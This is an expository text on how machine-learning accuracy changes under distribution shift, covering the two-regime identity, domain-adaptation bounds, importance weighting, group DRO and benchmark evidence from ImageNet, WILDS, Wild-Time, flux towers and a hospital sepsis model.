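Langosco and colleagues changed how their game-playing agents behaved by altering just 2% of the training levels. The effect of such a change generally depends on the model and the task. For a model that is already fitted, though, part of how its error depends on the sampled cases can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

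### The two-regime identity

Suppose cases come from two regimes, such as dry-season and rainy-season mangoes. A classifier has risk $R_0$ in the first regime and $R_1$ in the second. The second regime makes up a share $\pi$ of the training distribution and a share $q$ of the cases met in use. The risk on each mixture is a weighted average:

$$R_{\text{train}}=(1-\pi)R_0+\pi R_1,\qquad R_{\text{use}}=(1-q)R_0+qR_1.$$

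Subtracting the first from the second leaves $(\pi-q)R_0+(q-\pi)R_1$, so

$$R_{\text{use}}-R_{\text{train}}=(q-\pi)(R_1-R_0).$$

Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, a preprint about calm and crisis periods, gives this identity as a lemma.

Suppose the classifier mislabels 2% of dry-season mangoes and 40% of rainy-season ones, and 1% of the training distribution is rainy-season fruit. Its error rate on the training mix is $0.99\times 2\%+0.01\times 40\%=2.38\%$. If rainy-season fruit rises to 10% of purchases, the error rate becomes $0.9\times 2\%+0.1\times 40\%=5.8\%$. It has more than doubled, although the model is just as accurate on each kind of fruit as before. Each further percentage point of rainy-season fruit adds 0.38 points, and in the middle of the rainy season, when all purchases are rainy-season fruit, the error rate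 is 40%.

The gap is zero if the shares match or if the classifier does equally well in both regimes. The buyer needs $q$ and $R_1$ to predict the gap, but $R_1$ is hard to measure because rainy-season mangoes are rare in her records. If a test set contains ten of them and the classifier gets four wrong, her estimate of 40% has a standard error of about 15 points.

The identity also assumes that each regime stays the same. If next year's rainy-season mangoes differ from those in the existing data, $R_1$ itself changes, and matching the proportions does not correct for that.

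### How the mix shapes the model

So far we have held the model fixed, but $\pi$ also affects which model training produces. Training minimises the average error on the training mix, where the second regime counts only in proportion to $\pi$. Suppose a change to the classifier would eliminate the 40% error on rainy-season fruit but add errors on dry-season fruit. With $\pi=1\%$, the change lowers the training error only if the dry-season error rises by less than 0.4 points. For a buyer with $q=10\%$, the same change would lower the overall error even if the dry-season error rose by 4 points.

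Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) produced this effect in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of water or land. Most waterbirds appeared on water and most landbirds on land, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A ResNet-50 trained with a strong penalty on large parameters, which kept it from fitting every image, classified 97.6% of the training images correctly, but only 35.7% of those in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Its accuracy on test images from that group was 21.3%.

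With an ordinary penalty, the same network fitted every training image, including all 56 waterbirds on land. Its accuracy on the worst group of test images was 60.0%, compared with 97.3% on average. A flexible model can fit the rare group in training, but it may do so by memorising the few examples instead of learning a rule that covers new ones.

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves for linear regression that relying on a spurious feature, such as the background of an image, can lower the error on the training mix. That advantage lasts only while the mix stays the same. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) points out that in medical records, each patient group's share may reflect how often doctors happened to order a particular combination of tests, which can change as practice changes.

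### A bound on the error in use

Nobody can measure $R_1$ for a regime that has not arrived. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived an upper limit on the error in use that covers any change of distribution, not just a change in proportions. Let $P$ be the training distribution, $Q$ the distribution in use, and $\mathcal H$ a class of classifiers, such as all those that split the mango square with a straight line. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier $h$ in $\mathcal H$ satisfies

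$$R_Q(h)\;\le\; R_P(h)+\tfrac12\,\hat d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}+4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m')+\log(2/\delta)}{m'}}+\lambda .$$

A practitioner can estimate the first term, $R_P(h)$, from labelled cases kept out of training, and it is often the only term she has.

The divergence term, $\tfrac12\hat d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}$, measures how far the inputs have changed in ways that matter to this class. Any two classifiers in $\mathcal H$ disagree on some fraction of inputs from $P$ and some fraction of inputs from $Q$. The divergence term is the largest difference between these two fractions over all pairs of classifiers, estimated from $m'$ unlabelled inputs from each distribution. In practice, one trains another classifier to tell the two sets of inputs apart, and the better it does, the larger the divergence. This requires inputs from $Q$ but no labels, and nobody has those inputs before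 the new conditions arrive. For most classes, finding the best such classifier is computationally intractable, and a weaker one underestimates the divergence.

The square root allows for sampling error in that estimate. In it, $d$ is the VC dimension of $\mathcal H$, a measure of how flexible the class is. For straight-line classifiers with ten measurements, $d=11$. With $\delta=5\%$, the term then adds about 60 percentage points to the limit if there are 10,000 unlabelled inputs from each distribution, and about 7 if there are a million. (The lemma behind it supports a factor of 2 in place of 4, which would halve both figures.) Neural networks are much more flexible than straight lines, and Zhao notes that bounds of this general kind can be valid but loose for models that fit their training data exactly.

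The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest value of $R_P+R_Q$ that any classifier in $\mathcal H$ achieves. If it is large, no classifier in the class does well on both distributions. Estimating it takes labelled cases from $Q$, and somebody who had plenty of those could train on them directly. But the bound is useless without it. For example, if a new variety of mango has the same spread of colours and softness as the old one but the opposite relation to taste, the divergence is zero and only $\lambda$ accounts for the added error.

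The theory is more useful when a few labelled cases from $Q$ are available, for example when a new user of a spam filter has marked some messages by hand. Ben-David and colleagues minimise a weighted error, with weight $\alpha$ on the new user's messages and $1-\alpha$ on the large old collection. For any classifier, the weighted risk differs from the risk on $Q$ by at most $(1-\alpha)(\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}+\lambda)$. Raising $\alpha$ shrinks this difference but makes the result depend on fewer messages. In their experiments on classifying the sentiment of texts, intermediate values of $\alpha$ did better than using one source alone or counting every case equally.

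### Importance weighting and its price

If the inputs in use are known but their labels are not, a practitioner can reweight the old data. Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each training case $x$ by

$$w(x)=\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)},$$

the ratio of how common such a case is in use to how common it was in training. Shimodaira analysed the method for covariate shift in 2000. The weighted average loss on the training data is then an unbiased estimate of the loss in use, because

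$$\sum_x P(x)\,\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\,\ell(x)=\sum_x Q(x)\,\ell(x),$$

where $\ell(x)$ is the loss on case $x$. With two regimes, the weights are $q/\pi$ for the second regime and $(1-q)/(1-\pi)$ for the first.

The price is a noisier estimate. Suppose there are 10,000 cases, of which 1% come from a regime that makes up half of the target distribution. The 100 rare cases get weight 50 each, and the other 9,900 get weight 0.505. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted cases that would give an equally precise average:

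$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{10{,}000^2}{100\times 50^2+9{,}900\times 0.505^2}\approx 396.$$

Half of the estimate now depends on 100 cases, and the thousands of others cannot make up for how few those are. If the rare regime made up only 10% of the target, the effective sample size would be 5,500. If it made up half of the target but only one of the 10,000 cases came from it, the effective sample size would be 4.

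If the training data contain no rare cases, weighting cannot help. Poudel proves a lower limit on excess error in this situation. Suppose some input makes up a share $s$ of the second regime and never occurs in the first, and its correct label could be either of two. The training data are the same whichever label is correct, so for any learning method, at least one of the two possibilities makes it get that input wrong at least half the time. Its excess error in use is then at least $qs/2$, however many cases from the first regime it trains on.

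Weights are also unnecessary when the class of models contains the true rule, because that rule is best under every distribution of inputs. Tian (2024) shows this in *Lecture 3* for maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed answers most probable, and credits the initial analysis to Shimodaira. In that case, reweighting mostly adds noise. Weights matter when the model is too simple to be right everywhere. When a straight line is fitted to a curve, for example, the weights determine where the line fits well.

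### Why weights fade in networks that fit every point

Neural networks are usually flexible enough to fit their training data. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 photographs, with 5,000 images of each, and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had almost disappeared.

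They also compared 17 differently weighted versions, with nine copies of each voting on every test image. On average, 82% of the versions agreed on an image's label, compared with 78% of individual copies that differed only in their random seed. Voting removes some of the randomness, so the comparison slightly favours the weighted versions. The effect of weighting also faded when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases, but for the more extreme weights this took over 100 passes through the training data, and practitioners typically stop after three or four. Many networks in use may therefore still show some effect of weighting, and its size depends on when training stopped.

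*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a theory of the effect, and *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) gives the intuition for linear classifiers. If a boundary can separate the two classes, ordinary training moves it towards the position with the widest margin between it and the nearest points. Giving a point a weight of 3 has the same effect as including it three times, and duplicating a point doesn't change which position has the widest margin.

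*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result for regression. (ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary training on the unweighted average loss.) In a linear model, each training step adds some combination of the training inputs to the parameters. If there are more parameters than cases and the inputs are linearly independent, only one set of parameter values that training can reach fits every case exactly, so weighting the cases changes the path training takes but not where it ends. Zhai and colleagues confirmed this on six handwritten digits, where ordinary training, importance weighting and a method that kept adjusting its weights all ended with the same parameters. They extend the proof to very wide neural networks, assuming the network behaves almost like a linear model throughout training. Zhao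 warns that such theorems may not explain networks that learn new features, so Byrd and Lipton's experiments are better evidence about ordinary networks.

Byrd and Lipton found that penalizing large parameters restored some of the effect of importance weighting, but the size of the effect then depended on the strength of the penalty, which has no obvious connection to the target distribution. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not help. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), reached broadly the same conclusions.

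Wang and colleagues changed the loss function so that weighting some training points more heavily would keep its effect as training continues. Under the usual cross-entropy loss, a point that lies a distance $z$ on the correct side of the boundary contributes roughly $e^{-z}$. A weight of 256 turns this into $e^{-(z-5.5)}$, which is equivalent to moving the point 5.5 units closer to the boundary. That shift matters less as training increases all the distances. If the loss falls like $1/z$, the same weight is equivalent to dividing the distance by 256, which matters at any scale. In their idealised model of label shift, with one class $\tau$ times as common as the other in training, the best weights were around $\tau^3$ instead of the textbook $\tau$, or about 1,000 for a ten-to-one imbalance. On image data, the new loss beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9% in test accuracy.

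Discarding data from the common group can also work. Byrd and Lipton saw a clear effect when they removed images of one class, and Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) achieved low error on minority groups by discarding data where weighting had failed (*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*). They also found that making a network larger could raise its error on minority groups while lowering the average. When the rare group is very small, however, balancing the groups this way discards nearly all the data. In the example with 10,000 cases, balancing the two regimes leaves 200.

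### Training for the worst group

Importance weighting requires the target shares. Somebody who doesn't know them can instead train for the least favourable mix. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, divides the training data into groups in advance and chooses the model $f$ that solves

$$\min_f\;\max_{g}\;R_g(f),$$

where $R_g$ is the average loss in group $g$. This covers every mixture of the groups, because the risk on a mixture is an average of the group risks and cannot exceed the largest of them. In practice, the algorithm raises the weight of groups with high loss as training proceeds.

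Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues tested the method on the bird photographs and two other collections, CelebA and MultiNLI. The CelebA task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men. The MultiNLI task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" were a misleading sign of contradiction. The table gives test accuracy on the worst group, for models that fitted their training data almost perfectly and for models trained with stronger penalties and earlier stopping.

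| Data | Ordinary, full fit | Group DRO, full fit | Ordinary, tuned | Fixed weights, tuned | Group DRO, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

When a model fits every training case, its training loss is close to zero in every group, so Group DRO's worst-group objective has almost nothing left to reduce. Accordingly, at full fit, Group DRO made little or no difference on two of the three datasets. The paper describes the bird results as similar too, but 76.9% is much better than 60.0%. When stronger penalties or earlier stopping prevent a perfect fit, the model has to make some training errors, and the objective determines which groups they fall in.

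The improvement came with a drop of 1.4 to 3.5 points in average accuracy. Whether it is worth that drop depends on $q$. On the bird photographs, the tuned ordinary model had an average error of 3.0% and a worst-group error of 36.3%, while group DRO had 6.5% and 8.6%. By the same arithmetic as in the two-regime identity, group DRO has the lower overall error once extra cases from the ordinary model's worst group make up about 11% of the total.

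Group DRO depends on someone having identified the right groups and labelled the training cases accordingly. Very small groups are also difficult to handle. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026), a study of lung scans, had five training scans from women with squamous cell carcinoma. On small data sets the group weights can collapse onto a single hard group, so the study's method includes a term that pulls them back towards equality. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) emphasises that low training loss in a minority group does not guarantee good test accuracy there. Group DRO also does not protect against a regime that nobody sampled, because it minimises the maximum loss over the observed groups only.

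### How many cases does a long record contain?

The calculation that gave 396 assumed independent cases. Data collected over time are usually not independent, because regimes persist. Twenty-five years of daily share prices cover about 6,300 trading days. If calm periods last 1,000 trading days on average and crises last 50, the record contains about six of each. The roughly 300 crisis days therefore come from about six events, and days within one crisis have much in common.

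Poudel's preprint gives a way to count. It treats the regimes as a Markov chain, in which the probability of a switch tomorrow depends only on today's regime. Let $p_{01}$ be the daily probability of moving from calm to crisis and $p_{10}$ the probability of moving back. Poudel cuts the record into blocks of

$$b=\left\lceil\frac{\ln(nC)}{p_{01}+p_{10}}\right\rceil$$

days, long enough for the blocks to be nearly independent, and takes their number, $\lfloor n/b\rfloor$, as the effective sample size. Here $n$ is the number of days and $C$ is one divided by the long-run share of the rarer regime. For the example, $p_{01}=0.001$, $p_{10}=0.02$ and $C=21$, so each block is 562 days long and the 6,300 days count as 11.

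That figure is conservative because the guarantee has to cover every model in a class at once. To estimate only the share of crisis days, the standard correction for autocorrelation gives an effective sample size of about 67. The estimated share of 4.8% still has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, compared with 0.3 points if the days were independent. Recording prices every hour would multiply the number of rows, but the data would still contain only six crises.

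The share of future time spent in crisis is even less certain. With these numbers, a two-year period that starts in calm has a 60% chance of containing no crisis, but one average crisis would take up a tenth of it.

### Calm and crisis in equity markets

Poudel tested the two-regime account on ten share indices from North America, Europe and Asia, using data from 2000 to 2025. Poudel is an independent researcher who worked alone, and the study has not been peer reviewed. A statistical model divided the days into two regimes based on returns and recent volatility, and Poudel called the more volatile one "crisis". Poudel then trained five kinds of classifier on eight years of data to predict whether the index would rise or fall the next day, and tested them on the following two years. Moving this window through the record gave 84 test periods.

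For each period, Poudel calculated a penalty by multiplying $|q-\pi|$ by a measure of how easily a classifier can tell the two regimes apart. When the penalty used the value of $q$ that actually occurred, its Spearman rank correlation with the size of the gap between $R_{\text{use}}$ and $R_{\text{train}}$ was 0.729 (95% interval 0.635 to 0.801), and the correlation was positive for all ten indices. When the penalty used an estimate of $q$ made from the training years alone, the correlation was 0.084, and the interval included zero. Poudel concludes that the regimes are obvious in hindsight but that nobody can reliably predict their arrival from records of this length.

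The high correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the penalty and the gap share the factor $|q-\pi|$ by construction. The gap equals $(q-\pi)(R_1-R_0)$ by the identity, and the other factor in the penalty hardly varied (mean 0.93, standard deviation 0.02), so the penalty and the gap would usually rise and fall together. The regimes were also easy to tell apart partly because volatility both defined them and served as an input. Poudel took $R_0$ and $R_1$ from the test period for both sides of the comparison, which leaves out any loss caused by a new crisis differing from earlier ones.

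The failed forecast is more informative, but it is also limited. Poudel used the estimated probability $p_{01}$ that a calm day is followed by a crisis day in place of the future share $q$. When regimes persist, $p_{01}$ is a poor estimate of the share of crisis days over two years. In the example above, $p_{01}$ is 0.1%, while the expected share over two years that start in calm is about 4.3%. A better forecast might have helped somewhat, but it would still have been based on only six past crises.

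## How much accuracy is lost in practice when conditions change?

The two-regime identity can be calculated only with labelled cases from the new regime. Researchers have therefore assembled datasets that cover both old and new conditions, such as another hospital, later years or a warmer climate. They train a model on data from the old conditions, test it on data from both, and report the difference in accuracy, which ranges from a few percentage points to more than thirty.

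### Collecting ImageNet a second time

In the mildest case, the researchers tried to change nothing. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by following the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs with similar upload dates from the same website, Flickr, and paid crowd workers to pick out the images that showed a given object, using much the same instructions as before.

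Published classifiers were less accurate on the new images, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. With 10,000 test images, chance accounts for about one point either way, so it can't explain this drop.

A more worrying possibility was that years of tuning had fitted the models to the old test images. In that case the newest models, which had the most tuning behind them, should have lost the most. They generally lost slightly less. Each point of accuracy gained on the old ImageNet test went with about 1.1 points on the new one, and on CIFAR-10 with about 1.7. (Tuning could still have inflated all the old scores by a similar amount, as Recht and colleagues acknowledge.)

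The remaining explanation was the images themselves. Recht and colleagues recorded the share of the workers who had picked each image, and built three test sets from the same pool of photographs.

| How they chose the images | Average share of workers who picked an image | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Picked by at least 70% of workers | 85% | −3.2 points |
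| The most often picked in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain Flickr photographs whose labels the researchers had checked, yet accuracy differs by 14 points between them. That is about as large as the gap between the weakest and best convolutional networks they tested, excluding AlexNet and the SqueezeNet models tuned to match it.

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues traced most of the 11.8-point drop to this matching step. Scores from ten or so workers give only a rough estimate of how recognisable an image is. In a pool with many poor images, one that scores 70% is probably a little less recognisable than that, so the new images were harder than their scores suggested. The team estimated that correcting for this left only about 3.6 points unexplained. The drop therefore suggests that a change in difficulty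 too subtle for a careful team to notice can lower a classifier's accuracy by many points. It is poor evidence that models fail on images just like the old ones.

### A hospital the model has not seen

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets with distribution shifts that arise in real use. One of them, Camelyon17, consists of microscope slides of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients. The model receives a 96-by-96-pixel patch and must predict whether the central 32 by 32 pixels contain any tumour.

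*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al., 2021) reports that the training set has 302,436 patches from 30 slides, ten from each of three hospitals. One test set has 33,560 further patches from the same 30 slides, and the other has 85,054 patches from ten slides made at a different hospital. Half the patches in each set show tumour, so guessing would score 50%.

With ordinary training, accuracy averaged 93.2% on the familiar slides and 70.3% at the new hospital. The error rate more than quadrupled, from 6.8% to 29.7%. Accuracy also varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points on the familiar slides and 6.4 points at the new hospital.

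The first figure is probably optimistic, because a new patch from a slide the model has already seen is an easier test than a new slide. The second figure comes from only ten slides, so its 85,054 patches provide much less information than that many independent patches would. The new slides might also be harder to read, but that seems unlikely to be the main reason for the loss. Aguilar and colleagues held out a hospital from the same collection and recovered nearly all of the loss there by converting the images to a common stain.

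Other losses in WILDS were smaller but still substantial. A model that identifies animals in photographs from automatic cameras fell from 47.0 to 31.0 on cameras at new locations, on a score that counts rare and common species equally. Code completion accuracy fell from 75.4% to 67.9% in unfamiliar repositories. Changes can also compound, as in satellite images, where accuracy differed between world regions only when the test images came from later years than the training images.

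Koh and colleagues did not find the extra variation between training runs in new conditions that D'Amour and colleagues had reported. The standard deviation between runs averaged 2.6 points in new conditions and 2.0 in familiar ones, excluding two datasets with small test groups. They suggest that training on many domains (hospitals, cameras, repositories) and choosing settings on data from a separate unfamiliar domain may have limited the variation.

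These results don't show how often a change of conditions reduces accuracy, because Koh and colleagues selected datasets with large drops. They left out several others they had examined, in which accuracy fell only slightly. These included predicting the ratings of Amazon and Yelp reviews over time, and recognizing objects for self-driving cars in different places.

### Compared with what?

The usual measure of lost accuracy is the score on old cases minus the score on new ones. This mixes the effect of the shift with any difference in difficulty between the two sets. For instance, wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, and densely packed wheat heads are hard to detect even for a model trained on data from those regions.

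Koh and colleagues prefer to measure the loss by keeping the test cases fixed and varying the training data. They did this with microscope images of cells, where the model has to recognise which genetic treatment the cells received, and each batch of experiments looks a little different. The usual measure compares the same model's accuracy on old and new batches, which fell from 35.9% to 29.9%, a loss of 6 points. They then replaced some of the training images with images from the new batches, keeping the total the same. Accuracy on the remaining new images rose to 39.8%, which puts the loss at 9.9 points. The usual measure had understated it by over a third, mainly because the old test images contained more of a cell type on which the model did badly.

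A difference in accuracy between groups or places may not come from distribution shift. In records of pedestrians whom New York police stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon, predictions of who had one were much more accurate for some racial groups and locations than for others. Training specifically on the groups or locations with the worst results did not reduce these differences. Koh and colleagues attribute them to noisier data, possibly a result of biased policing, rather than to distribution shift, so more records of the same kind would not have helped.

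The loss also depends on what the model is allowed to use when it makes predictions. In an earlier competition on the cell images, the best entrants reached nearly perfect accuracy on the new batches. They had more detailed images, and every new batch contained some cells with a known treatment, which they used to adapt their models. They also exploited regularities in how the laboratory had arranged its plates, which would not work elsewhere.

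### Random and chronological splits

For data that change over time, the choice of test set matters even more. In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) trained models on the earlier years of five datasets, then tested them separately on records withheld at random from those years (10%, or 20% for the hospital data) and on records from later years.

| Task | Random test, same years | Later years |
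|---|---|---|
| Gender from US school yearbook portraits | 98.0% | 79.5% |
| Land use from satellite images | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Hospital readmission within 15 days | 73.0% | 61.3% |
| Death in hospital (ranking score) | 90.9% | 72.9% |
| News category from a headline | 79.4% | 70.4% |
| Research field from the title of a preprint | 53.8% | 45.9% |

The average loss in the table is 11.5 points, or about 15% of the starting score, though the paper's abstract gives 20%. As with WILDS, Yao and colleagues chose data with substantial drops, so a typical task may lose less. They also trained models on both periods together and concluded that the later years were not simply harder.

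A random split overstates future accuracy both because the test set has the same mixture of regimes as the training set and because records close together in time resemble each other. Suppose an instrument takes hourly readings and a researcher withholds a random tenth of them for testing. For 99% of the withheld readings, at least one adjacent reading is in the training data ($1-0.1^2=0.99$). A model can then score well by roughly memorizing each day's conditions, which doesn't help it predict next year's readings.

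Models also do worse when the test data come from groups that were missing from training. Chemists, for example, group molecules by their scaffold, the structural core that related molecules share. When Koh and colleagues split a collection of molecules at random into training and test sets, a model that predicts biological activity scored 34.4 in average precision, but it scored 27.2 when they tested it only on molecules with scaffolds absent from the training data.

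The loss grew over time for the hospital records and satellite images, but it can also shrink. The yearbook models, trained on portraits from before 1970, were more accurate on portraits from 1991–1996 than on those from 1981–1986, perhaps because some older styles had come back.

A random split can also lead developers to choose the wrong model. Koh and colleagues found that models chosen using validation data from unfamiliar domains did at least as well in new conditions as those chosen using familiar data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had reported the reverse in 2020 for DomainBed, their test suite for models that must work in unfamiliar domains. Its datasets have few domains, which can differ as much as cartoons and photographs, so a model's score on one unfamiliar domain may poorly predict its score on the next.

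### Did the inputs change, or the rule?

You can't tell from a drop in accuracy alone whether covariate shift or concept shift caused it. In *FLUXtrapolation*, Fries, Jung and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the two separately. Their data come from 207 towers that record how much carbon dioxide and water ecosystems exchange with the air. Most of the towers are in North America and Europe. Scientists train models on the tower data to predict this exchange from weather data, satellite measurements and vegetation type, then use the models to estimate it everywhere else.

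Fries and colleagues ran three tests: one on later years at the same sites (training up to 2018, testing from 2019 to 2022), one on 40 randomly chosen sites, and one on the 40 warmest sites. For the last two, they left the test sites out of the training data.

To measure the change in inputs, they trained a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs. Its accuracy rose from the first test to the third. To measure the change in the rule, they used importance weighting to make the test inputs resemble the training inputs. If $s(x)$ is the classifier's estimate of the probability that an input $x$ belongs to the test set, the weight is

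$$w(x)=\frac{1-s(x)}{s(x)}.$$

If the rule had stayed the same, a model's weighted error on the test data should have matched its error on held-out training data. The table shows how much higher the weighted test error was, as a percentage.

| Quantity predicted | Later years | New sites | Warmest sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water loss | 14.1% | 7.5% | 21.1% |
| Carbon uptake by plants | 13.5% | 16.6% | 2.4% |
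| Net carbon exchange | 9.1% | 9.2% | 3.2% |

So the rule changed noticeably even at the same sites, where the inputs hardly changed. This is probably because soil, undergrowth and other influences are missing from the inputs, much as the variety was missing from the mango buyer's records. At the warmest sites the inputs changed most, but the rule seemed to change least for both carbon quantities. That last result is shaky, because the figure for carbon uptake rises from 2.4% to 8.0% with a different reference distribution for the weights. The method also has to leave out inputs that occur almost only in one of the two sets, and those are the inputs on which a model has to extrapolate furthest.

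For water loss, the best model's hourly error at the median site (or site and year) was 0.039 mm in later years, 0.047 mm at new sites and 0.056 mm at the warmest sites, which is 44% higher than in later years. Some of this increase is because the warmest sites are harder to predict, since always predicting the same value also gave larger errors there. At new sites, the models were hardly better than a constant prediction at estimating how one year would differ from the next, which is necessary for understanding how ecosystems respond to an unusual year.

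### Accuracy on the line

If a shift lowers every model's accuracy by about the same amount, a developer can still use familiar data to choose between models. Miller and colleagues found that this often works. Across many models and several kinds of shift, including the wildlife photographs and satellite images in WILDS, models with higher in-distribution accuracy also tended to have higher out-of-distribution accuracy. The two accuracies fell close to a straight line when plotted against each other on a suitable scale. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) notes that several earlier benchmark papers had reported the same pattern.

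Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise. Every image has a difficulty $\tau$, which follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. A classifier with skill $s$ gets the image right with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Averaging over the test set gives an accuracy of

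$$\alpha=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

The transformed accuracy $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$ is a linear function of a classifier's skill. Plotting each classifier's transformed accuracy on one test set against its transformed accuracy on a harder one therefore gives a straight line. If the spread of difficulty is the same in both sets, every classifier's transformed accuracy is lower by the same amount on the harder set.

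The ImageNet figures fit this well. For the best classifier, $\Phi^{-1}(0.829)\approx 0.95$. Subtracting 0.34 gives 0.61, or 73% accuracy, close to the actual 72.2%. The same subtraction predicts accuracy to within about one percentage point for all eight ImageNet classifiers in the paper's main table, including an old one that scored 35.1% on the original test. Recht and colleagues stress that their model is an illustration and may not be the true explanation.

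On ImageNet, accuracy on the new test rises with accuracy on the old one, but the gap between them closes slowly. According to the linear fit, a classifier would need about 93% on the old test to reach 82.9% on the new one. Fitting the line also requires some information from the new conditions.

The relation was weaker on Camelyon17 and on some artificially corrupted images, and in other cases it can reverse. Suppose the sticker on a mango predicts correctly 95% of the time in the familiar market and 50% of the time elsewhere, while softness predicts correctly 85% of the time everywhere. The more a classifier relies on the sticker, the more accurate it is in the familiar market and the less accurate it is elsewhere, so choosing the classifier that does best in the familiar market means choosing the one that does worst elsewhere.

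Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant "nuisance" features can be enough to make the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy negative. They also prove a lower bound on a linear classifier's out-of-distribution error under these conditions. The mechanism is probably similar to the one that makes benign overfitting harmful when irrelevant features vary more. If this explanation is right, benchmarks with carefully checked labels may make the positive correlation look more general than it is. Shortcut features can also make the correlation negative.

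### Do training methods designed for robustness help?

Several training methods use the domain labels that ordinary training ignores. CORAL penalises a network if the averages and covariances of its internal features differ between domains. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) penalises features for which the best final classifier differs between domains. Koh and colleagues compared CORAL, IRM and group DRO with ordinary training. The table gives results for five of their collections.

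| Data | Ordinary, familiar conditions | Ordinary, new conditions | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 93.2 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| Animals at new camera locations | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Molecules with new scaffolds | 34.4 | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| Code in new repositories | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |
| Toxic comments, worst group | 92.2 | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

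The methods clearly helped only with the online comments, where the difficult group was rare in training but not absent, so giving it more weight could work. CORAL and IRM also gained this way, because the implementation happened to sample the rare group more often. (For this collection, the first column gives the average over all comments.) On the molecules, the penalties made even the training data hard to fit, and CORAL scored only 20.0 on it. Koh and colleagues describe the disappointing results as consistent with Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's earlier findings with DomainBed.

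*Wild-Time* compared ordinary training with twelve alternatives. On five of the six tasks, at least one alternative did better in later years, by up to about 5 points, but the best method differed between tasks. Elastic weight consolidation, which trains on one period after another while limiting changes to the parameters that mattered earlier, came first on hospital readmissions and preprint titles, but on deaths in hospital it scored 62.1 against 72.9 for ordinary training. Some of the improvements may be luck, since the best of twelve scores is likely to be high partly by chance, and some scores varied by 6 to 9 points between training runs.

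The 2026 results from the flux towers are similar. CORAL did about as well as an ordinary neural network and boosted trees. Group DRO was competitive at typical sites but did badly at the hardest warm sites, where its weekly estimates of water loss had larger errors than a constant prediction. Fries and colleagues call this a pilot study, and they tried only a few settings for each method, so better tuning might change the ranking of the methods somewhat.

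All of these methods search for whatever stays stable across the training domains, with no prior information about what that is. On Camelyon17, they did worse than ordinary training. The stain conversion by Aguilar and colleagues, which uses knowledge of how laboratories prepare slides, helped a lot. Training on much broader data is another possible remedy. These comparisons mostly used fairly small models.

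### Models already in use

Some systems have lost accuracy in actual use, not just on benchmarks that simulate it. Yao and colleagues describe a model that estimated the spread of flu from internet searches. It did remarkably well in 2008, but in 2013 its estimate was double the actual incidence.

A better-documented case is a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, includes the model in its software, and hundreds of hospitals have used it. In 2021, Wong and colleagues published an independent test on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model ranked a random stay with sepsis above a random stay without it 63% of the time, whereas Epic had reported 76% to 83%. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised an alarm for 18% of all stays and still missed 67%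 of the patients with sepsis.

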